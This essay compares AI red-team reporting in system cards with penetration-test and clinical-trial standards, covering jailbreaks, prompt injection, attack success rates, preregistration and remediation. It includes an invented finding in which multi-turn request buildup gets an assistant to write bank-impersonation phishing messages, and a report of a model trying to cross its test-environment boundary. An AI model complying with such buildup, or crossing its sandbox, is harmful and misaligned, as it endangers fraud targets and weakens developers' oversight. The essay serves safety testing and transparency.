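# Penetration-test and clinical-trial reporting standards as models for AI red-team reports

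## What AI red-team reports contain and what they leave out

AI red teaming means testing an AI system by deliberately trying to make it misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities. Companies that build large language models usually red-team them before release and publish some account of the results. Readers of many of these accounts cannot tell what the testers attacked, how hard they tried, what worked, or what the company changed afterwards. Penetration testing, in which security specialists attack a computer system at its owner's request, and clinical trials are older fields with settled conventions for similar reports. Whether AI developers should copy one field's conventions or need their own format depends first on what their current reports lack.

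The term "red team" comes from war games, in which a red team played the enemy against a blue team. In computer security it came to mean specialists who imitate attackers, and AI developers use it more loosely. In a typical AI exercise, testers learn what a model must not do and then try one strategy after another to make it do that, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) in its account of a December 2024 workshop on AI testing. Workshop participants acknowledged that no best practices for red-teaming yet existed. Testers may be subject experts, crowdworkers or other language models that write attacks automatically. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its training to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, that turns the model against its user. Testers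 who make many attempts often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts they judge successful.

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system to find weaknesses its owner can fix. The client and the testers first agree on rules of engagement, which cover targets, permitted methods, limits and contacts. The testers report each weakness as a finding, with evidence, repair advice and a severity rating based on how much harm the weakness could do and how easily someone could exploit it. After the owner makes repairs, a retest shows whether the weakness is gone. Sources disagree about how closely AI red teaming resembles this work. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) treats it as a specialised branch of cybersecurity red teaming, while CSET says the borrowed vocabulary fits AI systems imperfectly because people disagree about what it means to "break" a model.

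A randomised trial assigns participants to treatments by chance and compares how they fare. Before they know the results, the investigators preregister the trial by depositing a dated plan of its outcomes and analysis. The plan names one primary outcome on which readers are to judge the trial. If the investigators later report different outcomes without saying so, they have committed outcome switching, which anyone can detect by comparing the article with the plan. Medical journals also ask for CONSORT, a checklist and flow diagram that account for the participants from enrolment to analysis. These practices guard against investigators picking the results they like, a danger that penetration testers worry about much less.

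A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. For most outsiders it is the main source on how the developer red-teamed the model. The developer writes it, decides what goes in, and may revise it after release.

### Reporting in 2024

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six real exercises and then surveyed 104 research papers. They found the six by searching public reports and news stories: Microsoft's testing of Bing Chat, OpenAI's of GPT-4, DeepMind's of its language model Gopher, Anthropic's of Claude 1 and Claude 2, and a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference, where attendees attacked models from several developers. For each case, they asked which model was tested and at what stage, which risks the testing covered, who did it and with what resources, and what came of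 it. Companies do not publish everything, so the study measures what they disclosed, and they may have done far more than they reported.

Feffer and colleagues found no standard procedure or requirement for disclosure. Only three of the six accounts included specific examples of harmful behaviour, and only one of those three included its full dataset, of 38,961 attacks. Developers usually disclosed what crowdworkers cost, such as their hourly pay, and these testers spent some 30 to 50 minutes on a task. The accounts lacked such details for subject experts and automated attackers, who seem to have had more time and computing power, although two mentioned six to seven months of testing before release. None gave the full monetary cost, which Feffer and colleagues consider fairly safe to reveal.

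Results are hard to interpret when a report omits how much effort testers spent. In one exercise, testers with little time kept returning to the same kind of harm because the model produced it easily. A reader who sees many successes for that harm and none for others cannot tell whether the model resisted the other attacks or testers hardly tried them.

The reports were even vaguer about what happened after the exercises. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, and none led the developer to withhold the model. The remedies developers described ranged from concrete retraining methods to mere ideas. For models already open to the public, developers often gave no specifics, and there was no standard for reporting improvement. Feffer and colleagues often could not tell whether the developer had dealt with the risk.

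The surveyed papers use "red teaming" for many different activities. In 20 papers people attacked models by hand, in 42 they had help from AI, in 14 an algorithm modified a prompt until it worked, and in 28 the target was a particular component, such as an API or a step in training. Some researchers assumed an attacker who can only type prompts, while others assumed one who can poison the training data. Part of this variety comes from the survey's scope, which deliberately included work on jailbreaks. The survey's researchers concluded that treating red teaming as an answer to every regulatory worry "verges on security theater", and they drew up a bank of questions for future exercises.

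### What testers want reported

The complaints of 2024 came from readers of red-team reports. For *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, a poster at the DEF CON 34 conference in 2026, Ji and Shea-Blymyer interviewed 17 practitioners who do the testing. They found that the main influences on an exercise were the tester's organisation and its threat model, meaning its assumptions about who would attack, by what means and for what purpose. They attribute inconsistent reporting to how much the practice depends on context and qualitative judgement. The practitioners nevertheless agreed that a report must contain the threat model, details of the method, the harms that testing elicited, and information that someone can act on to reduce those harms.

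Seventeen interviews can show what testers want in reports, but not how often reports include it. The four items match the gaps that Feffer and colleagues had found from the outside, which makes the list more credible. The list also reflects a penetration tester's priorities. "Harms elicited" covers attacks that worked, but does not clearly cover failed attacks or a round of testing that the developer chose to leave out, which a clinical trialist would ask about first.

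### System cards in 2026

By spring 2026 developers were publishing many more numbers, but they were reporting different kinds. VentureBeat, a trade publication, compared how two companies had reported on prompt injection. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a single score of 0.963 for robustness against attacks the company already knew about, where higher is better. Anthropic gave attack success rates, where lower is better, for four settings in which an attacker adapted to the model's behaviour, and it added a week-long bug bounty. Readers could not use these figures to rank the two companies' models.

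OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September with the company's flagship model, is much more detailed. It states that OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the extra filters that protect the public product. One test used a fixed set of hostile prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, written by attacker models. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, a sensible way to check whether the model had merely learned to recognise familiar attacks. OpenAI reports the share of prompts that Astra refused, with 95% confidence intervals. In another test, automated attackers conversed with the model over several turns and adjusted their approach. When the attackers were allowed *n* attempts, Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. The prose on these two tests omits the number of prompts and conversations,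 and who or what graded the answers.

For prompt injection, OpenAI also brought in Gray Swan, a company that sells automated red-teaming tools. On 1,810 selected attacks, the estimated chance that an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This result includes the number of attacks, the number of attempts and a comparison with an earlier model.

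What happened to the jailbreaks that testers found is much harder to trace. In the card's overview, OpenAI mentions "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation" and regression tests, which replay jailbreaks from earlier rounds against the new model. In neither the overview nor the section on robustness does OpenAI report how many jailbreaks testers found, how serious they were or how many still work. In another post about the release, OpenAI says that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That rate doesn't show whether the model's answers to the other 8.5% were trivial or dangerous.

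The detail Anthropic reports varies from one test to the next. On a web page that summarises its system cards, Anthropic (2026) describes a test of attacks on Claude Fable 5.1, a September 2026 model, while it operated a computer by clicking and typing. An adaptive attack tool from Gray Swan made 200 attempts at each of 14 test cases. Two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.07%), each in a different case, and the rate was the same with Anthropic's extra safeguards switched on. Claude Opus 5 had five successes, a difference Anthropic describes as indistinguishable from noise. The summary includes most of what a sceptical reader would ask for, but it omits what the two successful attacks made the model do and whether Anthropic has since blocked them.

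The same page gives much less detail on the expert red teaming of Claude Opus 5.5, released later that month, although more depends on the results. Experts tested whether the model could help develop new chemical or biological weapons. They found that it struggled to produce original ideas, sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on abstracts, and made errors that users without the relevant expertise missed. Partly on this basis, Anthropic concluded that the model remains below the company's threshold for such weapons. The summary omits the number of experts, the hours they spent, and a list of the tasks they attempted. Anthropic refers readers to the full card for its complete published results.

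### Seven gaps

AI red-team reports have included many more numbers since 2024, but they still leave out much the same kinds of information. Some published tests include several of the seven missing kinds, but few include them all.

1. Scope and threat model. A report should state which system the testers attacked, in the role of which attacker, looking for which harms, and what they knowingly left alone. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) provides evidence that this matters: the kind of risk named in the testers' instructions changed what they elicited about as much as a change of model did. Few harms in some area may therefore reflect the instructions. In a survey of red-teaming tools CSET gives a plain case. A tool that tricks an office assistant into emailing secrets to an outsider shows little about whether the same assistant might destroy digital infrastructure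 on its own while working for an honest user.

2. Version and configuration. The model alone and the model behind its filters are different targets. OpenAI's 8.5% for Astra comes from a version with safeguards enabled. Anthropic reports 7.1% for its small model Claude Haiku 5.5, also for success within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark, but tested without its extra protections. The two figures look comparable and are not.

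3. Number of attempts and hours. Anthropic's 0.07% for Fable 5.1 is a rate per attempt, and its 7.1% for Haiku 5.5 is the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. A model can have a low rate of the first kind and a high one of the second. For human testers the equivalent information is how many people worked, for how long and with what expertise.

4. Rule for judging success. In its multi-turn jailbreak test OpenAI scored answers by whether they could meaningfully help with the harmful request. A stricter team might count any answer short of a refusal and get a higher rate from the same conversations. Readers also need to know whether a person or a model did the judging. (Whether such rates measure anything stable is a separate dispute.)

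5. Unreported results. Nobody can notice the absence of a test without a list of the tests that the developer ran. OpenAI does announce in the Astra card that it has dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models do almost perfectly on them, and readers know of the change only because OpenAI chose to mention it.

6. Severity. A success rate gives an embarrassing answer and a dangerous one the same weight. Both companies grade severity when they study misbehaviour by the model itself. Anthropic, for instance, found that Opus 5.5 tried to cross the boundary of its test environment in 1.5% of cases and rated every case low, since the model only read data and reported what it had done. The jailbreak and prompt-injection results described above carry no such grades.

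7. Fate of each finding. For every successful attack a reader would like to know whether the developer fixed the weakness, put a filter in front of it, accepted the risk or left it open, and whether anyone tried the attack again afterwards.

Reporting templates written for AI, among them *STREAM (ChemBio)* for chemical and biological evaluations, aim at parts of this list.

### An invented exercise

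In this invented exercise, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, a developer asks a red team to test a chat assistant. The team draws up 12 attack objectives, labeled A to L, each a specific thing the assistant should never do. It holds 200 conversations on each objective, 2,400 in all, and records a success whenever the assistant does the forbidden thing.

| Objective | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
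|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 24 | 12% |
| B | 200 | 6 | 3% |
| C to L (ten objectives) | 2,000 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 2,400 | 30 | 1.25% |

The developer could truthfully write in its system card that 1.25% of attacks succeeded (30 of 2,400). But that figure would mislead almost every reader about objective A, on which about one conversation in eight succeeded, nearly ten times the published rate.

The overall success rate depends heavily on how many objectives the team chose. If the team had tested only A and B, the same 30 successes would have given a rate of 30 in 400, or 7.5%. If it had added 12 objectives on which every attack failed, the rate would have been 30 in 4,800, or about 0.6%. The assistant is equally weak on objective A in all three versions of the test. Readers also cannot interpret the ten zeros without knowing how the testers went about the attacks, because a poor attack on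 objective F and a sound defence against a good one both produce a zero. The counts also do not show which weakness deserves attention first, because the six successes on B might be far more harmful than the 24 on A.

Anthropic reports an overall chance of 7.1% that an attack on Haiku 5.5 succeeds within 15 attempts. The chance was 0.2% in coding, 4.0% in the use of software tools, and 24.4% when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. Anthropic printed this breakdown next to the total, so a customer who wants Haiku 5.5 to operate a computer can see that the relevant figure is more than three times the overall one.

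## The case for reporting AI red teaming like a penetration test

A company that hires penetration testers wants to know which systems they attacked, how they got in, how much damage an intruder could do by the same route, and what to repair first. Testers organize their reports to answer these questions, while AI system cards leave similar questions unanswered. Advocates of the penetration-test model conclude that AI developers can borrow the existing format.

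Two documents describe the conventions in detail. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as SP 800-115, advises US federal agencies on testing their own systems. Other organisations can choose to follow it. Working testers wrote the other document, the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES). They covered reports as well as tests because, they explain, a test standard that left the report undefined "would be useless".

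### Rules of engagement, scope and exclusions

Scarfone and colleagues divide a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting, and reporting runs alongside the other three phases. Planning already produces a document, the rules of engagement. Their template for it covers the purpose and limits of the test, people and schedule, communication, target systems, permitted and forbidden activities, the reports due, and signatures from the test team's leader and the client's senior managers.

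The list of targets includes an "exclude list" of systems that testers must leave alone. A client might put its payroll database there because it cannot risk the database crashing. The NIST guide also calls for a statement of forbidden activities "in a way that leaves no room for interpretation", which is harder to write when the tester or the target is an AI agent that picks its own steps. Anyone who compares the test report with this document can see which systems withstood attack and which were never tested.

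PTES's *Pre-engagement Interactions* uses "rules of engagement" more narrowly, to mean how the testers attack, while the scope sets what they attack. The two subjects get separate meetings to avoid confusion. Testing can't start until the client has signed a permission to test. The client can't give that permission for anyone else, so if a cloud company hosts the target, the cloud company must agree too. Many AI products run on another firm's model, and their testers would face the same problem.

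PTES also shows why the number of targets is a poor measure of effort. In its example, a client pays $100,000 for a test of 100 network addresses, or $1,000 each. If the client instead wanted one critical application tested at that rate, the testers would earn $1,000 for a single address that took far more work, and the low fee would tempt them to do an incomplete job. The number of attack objectives in an AI exercise is an equally poor measure of effort.

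Both documents cover changes to the plan during a test. The NIST guide requires testers to get permission, normally in writing, from the person who signed the agreement before departing from it. PTES's *Reporting* requires them to list every changed objective at the front of the final report and attach the letter of amendment. A client can therefore see whether the testers replaced a hard goal with an easy one, but outsiders can see this only if the client shows them the report.

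### Method, findings and summary

The PTES report has two halves, each for different readers. The executive summary gives managers the purpose of the test, an overall risk score and the reasons for it, statistics on the findings, and a prioritized schedule of repairs. In the sample text, the client scores seven, an "elevated" risk, because the testers found one high-risk weakness and several medium ones. The worst was a set of default passwords on the company's public website. A manager can learn the score, the main reason for it and roughly how much work the repairs will take from the summary alone.

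Engineers get a technical report that retraces the attack. It first lists the people involved, the systems tested, the objectives, the scope, the strength of the test and the grading scheme. The testers then describe what they learned about the target, which weaknesses they suspected, and which of these they confirmed by exploiting them. This distinction matters in security work because automated scanners raise many false alarms. Scarfone and colleagues prefer to check suspected weaknesses by hand rather than with a second scanner, which may well repeat the first one's mistakes.

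After confirming a weakness, penetration testers find out what an attacker could gain from it. PTES calls this stage post-exploitation and considers linking a weakness to its actual impact among the most critical parts of any test. After breaking into one machine, testers check which business systems and protected data they can reach from there, and whether anyone notices. AI red-team reports often stop before this stage, after reporting a jailbreak rate.

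Penetration testers must back up each finding without causing damage. PTES compares this to proving that the vault door was open without taking the money. A tester who has reached a database of medical records can take screenshots of its structure and file permissions without reading the records. Similarly, a red team that has obtained dangerous instructions from a model could include an expert's assessment of them instead of the instructions.

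The testers then rate each finding, using a scoring method they agreed on with the client before the test so that neither could choose a flattering scale once the results were in. They also look for the root cause, which PTES says "is never a patch". If one server lacks an update, the cause is the process that allowed this, and fixing only that server will leave others exposed. Scarfone and colleagues likewise want advice for every finding, and it may concern policy or training as well as software.

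Penetration-testing guidance is uneven on how to report failed attacks. For social engineering, in which testers trick staff into actions such as giving away passwords, the NIST guide calls for a detailed account of both successful and failed tactics so that the client can adjust its training. PTES calls for the ratio of successes to failures in phishing tests. For direct attacks on machines, its outline calls for details of the attacks tried against each compromised machine, but has only a heading, with no further detail, for machines that were not compromised. A client could therefore learn that attacks on a server failed without learning how hard the testers had tried. The ten objectives with no successes in the invented exercise raise the same doubt about the testers' effort.

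The information needed for a better report usually exists. Scarfone and colleagues tell testers to log the time, type, tool and commands of every test, partly so that the client can distinguish their activity from a real intruder's and partly to protect them if someone blames them for a crash. An AI red team that kept such a log could count its attempts exactly.

### Fixes and retests

Under the NIST guide, the report leads to a plan of action with a specific, measurable task for each weakness. Staff try the repair on a copy of the system, since a patch can break things, and the managers responsible for changes then approve it. After installation, somebody verifies the repair. The plan stays open, with each task marked as done, partly done or waiting on someone else.

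A team can verify repairs by auditing or retesting the system. Alternatively, the responsible staff can sign a statement that they made the repairs, which is cheaper but riskier. Scarfone and colleagues add that a retest confirms a repair only if it copies the original test exactly. Copying it and counting attempts both require a precise record of that test.

In commercial work, the retest depends on the contract. PTES discusses retests in its section on start and end dates, as a common way for a project to go over budget, and advises testers to set a deadline for any retest after they deliver the final report. It still urges them to do the retest well, because existing customers are the best source of future work. Security testing has a convention for closing a finding, but a client who doesn't ask for a retest may never get one.

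### Threat-led tests of European banks

The European Union has turned these conventions into law for its most important financial firms. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers how financial firms withstand computer failures and attacks, requires some of them to undergo threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate the attackers most likely to target that firm. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules, following an older European framework called TIBER-EU. The rules cover systemically important banks, the largest payment firms and insurers, and some stock exchanges and clearing houses, although the responsible authority can exempt a firm when a test isn't justified.

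An ordinary penetration test often examines one system in isolation, while a threat-led test covers the whole organisation, including its staff, and runs on live systems. The firm's defenders, the blue team, don't know about it. The only people who do are a small control team and top management at the firm, the testers, an outside company that supplies intelligence on likely attackers, and the authority, whose test managers follow every phase.

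The bank drafts the scope, selecting critical functions by set criteria such as how much their failure would hurt the financial system. The bank's management body and the authority must both approve the document. The intelligence company then proposes attack scenarios, and the leader of the control team picks at least three. At most one may rest on a speculative threat, and the others must reflect known attackers. The testers turn the scenarios into a plan with "flags", the specific objectives they will try to reach. Once the control team and the authority have approved the plan, the testers need the consent of the control team's leader and the test managers to change the flags, targets or timetable.

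| Document | Who writes it | Who approves or receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope specification | Bank | Bank's management body and the authority approve | 6 months after the authority orders the test |
| Threat intelligence report | Outside intelligence company | Authority approves | Before the test plan |
| Red team test plan | Testers | Control team and authority approve | Before the attack |
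| Red team test report | Testers | Control team, which passes it to the blue team and the test managers | 4 weeks after the attack ends |
| Blue team test report | Defenders | Control team, which passes it to the testers and the test managers | 10 weeks after the attack ends |
| Summary of findings | Bank | Authority approves | 8 weeks after the authority finds both test reports complete |
| Remediation plan | Bank | Authority and the bank's supervisor | The same 8 weeks |

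The attack lasts at least 12 weeks, and the testers report progress every week. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that strong outer defences don't leave the inner ones untested. OpenAI's tests of Astra without its product filters served a similar purpose.

Once the control team has told the defenders about the test, they must write their own report of the attack, and then they and the red team replay it. Comparing the two teams' accounts shows which attacks the defenders missed. AI developers could do something similar by comparing the red team's log with the record of what their filters and monitors flagged.

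For every finding, the remediation plan must describe the shortcoming, its root cause, the proposed repair with its priority and expected completion, the staff responsible, and the risk of leaving the shortcoming unrepaired. Where relevant, it must also cover risks created by the repair.

At the end, the authority issues an attestation. The European Commission ties it to compliance with the testing rules, and a bank can lose it if those involved breach secrecy or act unethically. It certifies that the test was done properly, so a bank with serious weaknesses can still earn one. If a developer advertised such a certificate for an AI model, customers might wrongly assume the model had no serious weaknesses.

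The rules are also strict about who does the testing. An outside team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two more testers with at least two years each. A bank may use its own staff, but it must say so in the test report and the summary, and it must use outside testers for every third test.

Speed is the main obstacle to copying this regime for AI. A bank that used every deadline would submit its remediation plan at least 18 weeks after the end of a 12-week attack. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 within a single month. A developer could test its standing safeguards on the bank timetable, but couldn't test each new model that way before release.

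### One discipline or two

*From Firewalls to Frontiers*, by a group based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that AI red teaming should become a branch of cyber red teaming. A chatbot or an AI agent consists of one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software, and the group reasons that an attacker will go for the weakest part, whether that is a model or the software. The group defines red teaming as imitating attackers, which a team that tests only the model or only the software doesn't do.

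The group then says AI red teaming lacks formal procedures, realistic imitation of adversaries, responsible disclosure of weaknesses and mature tools. Security testers have an established remedy for each: rules of engagement, structured threat models, coordinated vulnerability disclosure (warning affected companies before publishing a weakness) and shared tool libraries. Building on these would be quicker and cheaper than starting from scratch. Cyber red teams also need AI specialists, and they have adapted to new technology before, including the internet, cloud services and connected household devices.

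As evidence of the divide, the group compared the stages of a test described in 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming, all from an earlier systematic review. All the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, but none described pre-engagement work, scanning, vulnerability analysis or exploitation of ordinary software. The cyber papers covered more of the stages, but none described an attack on an AI component.

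The split overstates the difference in practice. The comparison covers what researchers wrote in papers, and an academic who attacks a model on a laboratory computer has no client to agree a scope with. The stages also come from cybersecurity, so AI work was always likely to score badly on some of them. Scanning, for example, means searching a network for machines and services, and a tester with only a chat window has little to scan. The finding on pre-engagement is harder to excuse, because researchers can state the target, attacker and purpose of any test.

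The group's other main theme is mutual accountability, meaning that the host (the organisation that owns the system) and the red team have specific duties to each other. The group lists these duties in a table, paraphrased below.

| Subject | Host's duties | Red team's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of engagement | Define the scope, the desired outcomes, the likely attackers and the evidence the team should deliver | Advise from experience, follow the rules and put the host's goals first |
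| Legal position | Protect good-faith testing through bug bounties and exemptions for research | Test in good faith and stay within the limits |
| Publication | Set a disclosure policy and allow publication after a grace period | Report weaknesses as the policy requires |
| Warning others | Settle who runs coordinated disclosure and tell the team how it is going | Run it if responsible, and otherwise consider following up |

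In the group's view, leading AI companies' usage policies often fail to protect researchers who test in good faith, while researchers often skip the usual disclosure steps or attack under unrealistic assumptions. To show the effects of poor coordination, the group describes a method for extracting a model's training data. Researchers reported the method to OpenAI, which fixed the weakness, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

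The example supports industry-wide disclosure more than it supports the penetration-test report, because even a perfect report to OpenAI would have left Google uninformed. The right to publish after a grace period, in the table's third row, also fits a hired tester poorly. Scarfone and colleagues note that a client's lawyers may require outside testers to sign nondisclosure agreements, and the bank rules forbid unauthorised disclosure of results. The right to publish comes from a different part of security practice, in which independent researchers find flaws in products that others use. AI developers who copied only the contract between client and tester would get a good report that the public might never see.

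The Carnegie Mellon group also describes the opposing view, that AI systems are fundamentally different from software and that red teams for each should focus on its particular problems. Supporters of this view want separate centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI weaknesses and separate bug bounties with different rules. They also fear that making AI red teaming follow cybersecurity practices would impose the wrong structure while the field is changing fast.

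The group replies that even if the systems differ in kind, the vulnerabilities do not, because an attacker takes the easiest path, whatever kind of problem it involves. Safe components can also combine into an unsafe system, and a secure system can contain an insecure model if the right controls surround it. Testers who specialise in one half would miss both possibilities.

This works well when an attacker wants to steal data through an office assistant. It works less well for harms that involve no intruder. The group itself names some of these, such as damage to users' mental health and models that act against their developers' intentions, where the software is in effect the adversary. It advises teams to bring in psychologists, chemists or virologists depending on the risk, and accepts that many AI weaknesses have no known fix, which makes AI red teaming quite different from penetration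 testing.

A company that ignores its penetration-test report mostly endangers itself, whereas an AI developer that ignores a finding may endanger strangers, such as the targets of a fraud its model helped to write, and so has less reason to act on the report. Europe's bank rules address a similar problem, because a bank's collapse would harm people who had no say in its security. Under those rules, the authority approves the test's scope and receives the remediation plan. The case for using penetration testing as a model for AI is strongest for this supervised version, but AI developers have no equivalent supervision.

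### Objective A as a finding

The invented exercise can show what the format adds. On objective A, the red team succeeded in 24 of 200 conversations. Suppose the objective was to make the assistant write a message that pretends to be from the recipient's bank and asks for a password. A finding, also invented, might read as follows:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Assistant writes bank-impersonation messages when a request builds up over several turns |
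| Target | The release candidate of a named date, with the public product's filters switched on |
| Attacker | A member of the public with an ordinary account and no technical skill |
| Excluded | Sending the messages; conversations in languages other than English |
| Method and effort | 200 conversations, 50 for each of four approaches; four testers, ten hours each |
| Rule for success | The message is ready to send without editing; two people judge, and a third settles disagreements |
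| Result | Request built up over several turns: 20 of 50. Claimed professional purpose: 3 of 50. Fictional story: 1 of 50. Direct request: 0 of 50 |
| Evidence | Reference numbers of the 24 transcripts, which the developer holds in a restricted file |
| Impact | Recipients could lose money; they take no part in the conversation and cannot protect themselves |
| Severity | High, on the scale that both parties fixed before the test |
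| Probable cause | The filter checks each message separately and misses a request spread over several |
| Advice | Make the filter read the whole conversation; add conversations of this type to the model's refusal training |
| Owner and date | Head of the safeguards team; 30 days |
| Status | Open; the red team will repeat the same test after the repair |

The developer can now act on the 12% figure. It is an average of four very different rates, and one approach accounts for 20 of the 24 successes. The overall rate would have been 4 in 150, or under 3%, without that approach, and about 40% if the team had used only that approach.

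The probable cause is the hardest row to fill in honestly. A security tester can usually point to the faulty setting or line of code. Here the testers can explain why the filter failed, but they can only guess why the model complied with the request. The Carnegie Mellon group lists this opacity among the properties that set AI apart from ordinary software. The cause the testers did find is in the software around the model, so a team that tested only the model would have missed it.

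The table also has a row that the PTES outline lacks, for the rule for deciding whether an attack succeeded. A penetration tester who has read the password file knows the attack succeeded, but the testers of objective A have to decide how good a fraudulent message must be to count as a success.

### The gaps it would fill

If AI developers adopted this format and it worked as its advocates hope, its rules of engagement would fill gap 1 (scope and threat model), its inventory of systems would fill gap 2 (version and configuration), its ratings would fill gap 6 (severity), and its plan of action and retest would fill gap 7 (what happened to each finding). Reporting on gap 7 would improve most, because current system cards contain so little about it.

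Penetration-test reporting would narrow gaps 3 and 4. Testers who keep the log that Scarfone and colleagues describe have a record of the number of attempts and the hours spent (gap 3), but PTES asks for little detail on failed attacks. The closest match to a rule for judging success (gap 4) is the set of flags in a bank test, which the testers and the bank agree on in advance. Flags suit objectives that testers either reach or don't, so they fit poorly when answers vary in how harmful they are.

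Gap 5, unreported results, would stay largely open. An honest penetration-test report lists its exclusions and changed objectives, but readers of the client's public account would not learn of a test that the client left out entirely. In the bank regime, the authority would know about such a test because it ordered the test and approved the plan. AI developers commission their own tests and write their own system cards, so readers would have to trust that the list of tests is complete.

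## The case for reporting AI red teaming like a clinical trial

Like readers of system cards today, readers of medical journals once couldn't tell which tests had been left out. A drug company could run several trials and publish only the favourable ones, and an investigator could measure many outcomes and report only those that came out well. Trialists responded with preregistration, and advocates of the clinical-trial model want AI developers to do the same.

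### From registration to the published article

Investigators enter a trial in a public registry, with a number and a date, before they enroll the first participant. If the sponsor never publishes a disappointing result, the entry still shows that someone planned the trial.

A trial's protocol is its full plan, covering who may take part, what treatment they get, what the investigators will measure and how they will analyse it. SPIRIT, a checklist for writing protocols, was published in 2013 and has a 2025 edition that matches CONSORT's. According to *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a clear protocol makes undeclared changes of plan less likely.

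The protocol also names the primary outcome, so that investigators can't choose it after seeing the results. Suppose a drug does nothing, and the investigators measure 20 unrelated outcomes, calling a result significant if chance alone would produce it one time in 20. The probability that at least one outcome looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so investigators who choose their outcome afterwards will usually have a false success to report. Naming one outcome beforehand reduces that chance to 5%. The name must be specific, because "blood pressure" could mean the final reading or the change since the start. Under CONSORT, authors therefore state the exact measurement, how they summarised it and when they took it.

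CONSORT covers the published article. Its 2025 edition has 30 items, including the registration number, where to find the protocol, and the funders' role. Authors must list and explain important changes made after the trial began, and say whether each extra analysis was planned or post hoc. A flow diagram shows how many participants were enrolled, allocated to each treatment, followed up and analysed, which helps stop investigators from quietly dropping people. If patients who feel worse on a drug leave the trial and the investigators analyse only those who stayed, the drug will look better than it is.

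Authors must also say how they looked for harms and report all those that occurred in each group, because an article can describe a drug's benefits thoroughly but be vague about its side effects. AI safeguards also have side effects. A model that refuses every chemistry question will resist every chemical-weapons jailbreak but be useless to a chemistry student, so a report on its resistance should also include how often it refuses harmless requests.

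Trial abstracts need to be checked against the full article. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that found claims in abstracts that the full article contradicted or left out. A company's launch post could differ from its system card in the same way.

CONSORT is a list of things to disclose, so a badly designed trial can satisfy every item. Hopewell and colleagues warn against using it to grade the quality of trials. One extension, CONSORT-AI, covers trials of medical treatments that include AI, such as software that reads scans. Despite its name, it is not a standard for AI red teaming.

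### Why advocates want the plan on record

An AI developer decides which version to attack, how many attempts to allow, what counts as success and which results to publish. Each decision may be defensible, but a developer who makes them after seeing the results can report a low success rate without stating anything false. In the invented exercise, the developer could leave out objectives A and B and truthfully report no successes in 2,000 conversations. If all 12 objectives had been registered beforehand, anyone who had seen the list could tell that two were missing.

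*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) calls preregistration the most important protection against explanations invented after the fact, and says it is virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) says outsiders can rarely repeat a red-team exercise from its short summary in a system card.

However, AI developers and drug companies have opposite incentives. A drug company hopes its trial will find a difference, while an AI developer usually hopes a safety test will find nothing. A small, weak study is likely to miss a real effect, which can hurt the drug company but help the developer. If the trial rules guarded only against false successes, they would not address this problem, which is the main danger in AI testing.

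Vaccaro and colleagues reverse some of the usual statistical priorities. They want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety. They would correct only lightly for the number of outcomes tested, because missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm. They also want researchers who find no significant difference to run an equivalence test, which checks whether any remaining difference is too small to matter. They propose that national AI safety institutes run a restricted-access repository for registering studies, where independent reviewers would examine each plan before data collection.

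Registration also depends on an accurate start date for testing. A drug company would struggle to test a drug secretly on hundreds of patients in 20 hospitals and register the trial afterwards, but an AI developer can run thousands of automated conversations overnight, look at the results and register the same test the next morning. Someone outside the developer would have to confirm when testing began, perhaps by checking its logs.

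### A preregistered study of safety benchmarks

Gringras, a physician at Harvard, used several clinical-trial methods to test whether scaffolds change a model's scores on AI safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. A scaffold is software that calls the model several times and may divide up the task. Companies usually put benchmark questions to a model directly, but many products run the model inside a scaffold.

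He tested six models, each directly and in three scaffolds. In one scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the first copy's answer. In another, called map-reduce, the model split a question into parts, answered them separately and combined the answers. The benchmarks measured bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe) and whether the model refused the right requests. Before collecting data, he registered his hypotheses, main statistical model and scoring rules on the Open Science Framework, a public repository.

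He collected 62,808 answers and analysed 60,112. He accounts for the other 2,696 much as a clinical trial researcher would in a flow diagram. Of these, 2,000 came from the wrong version of Google's Gemini, 625 were empty, 66 had a stored prompt that belonged to a different question, and the scoring model failed on five.

He also blinded the scoring by using software to remove clues to which model and scaffold had produced an answer before a model judged it. This applied to only 19% of the answers, because the rest were multiple-choice and needed no judge.

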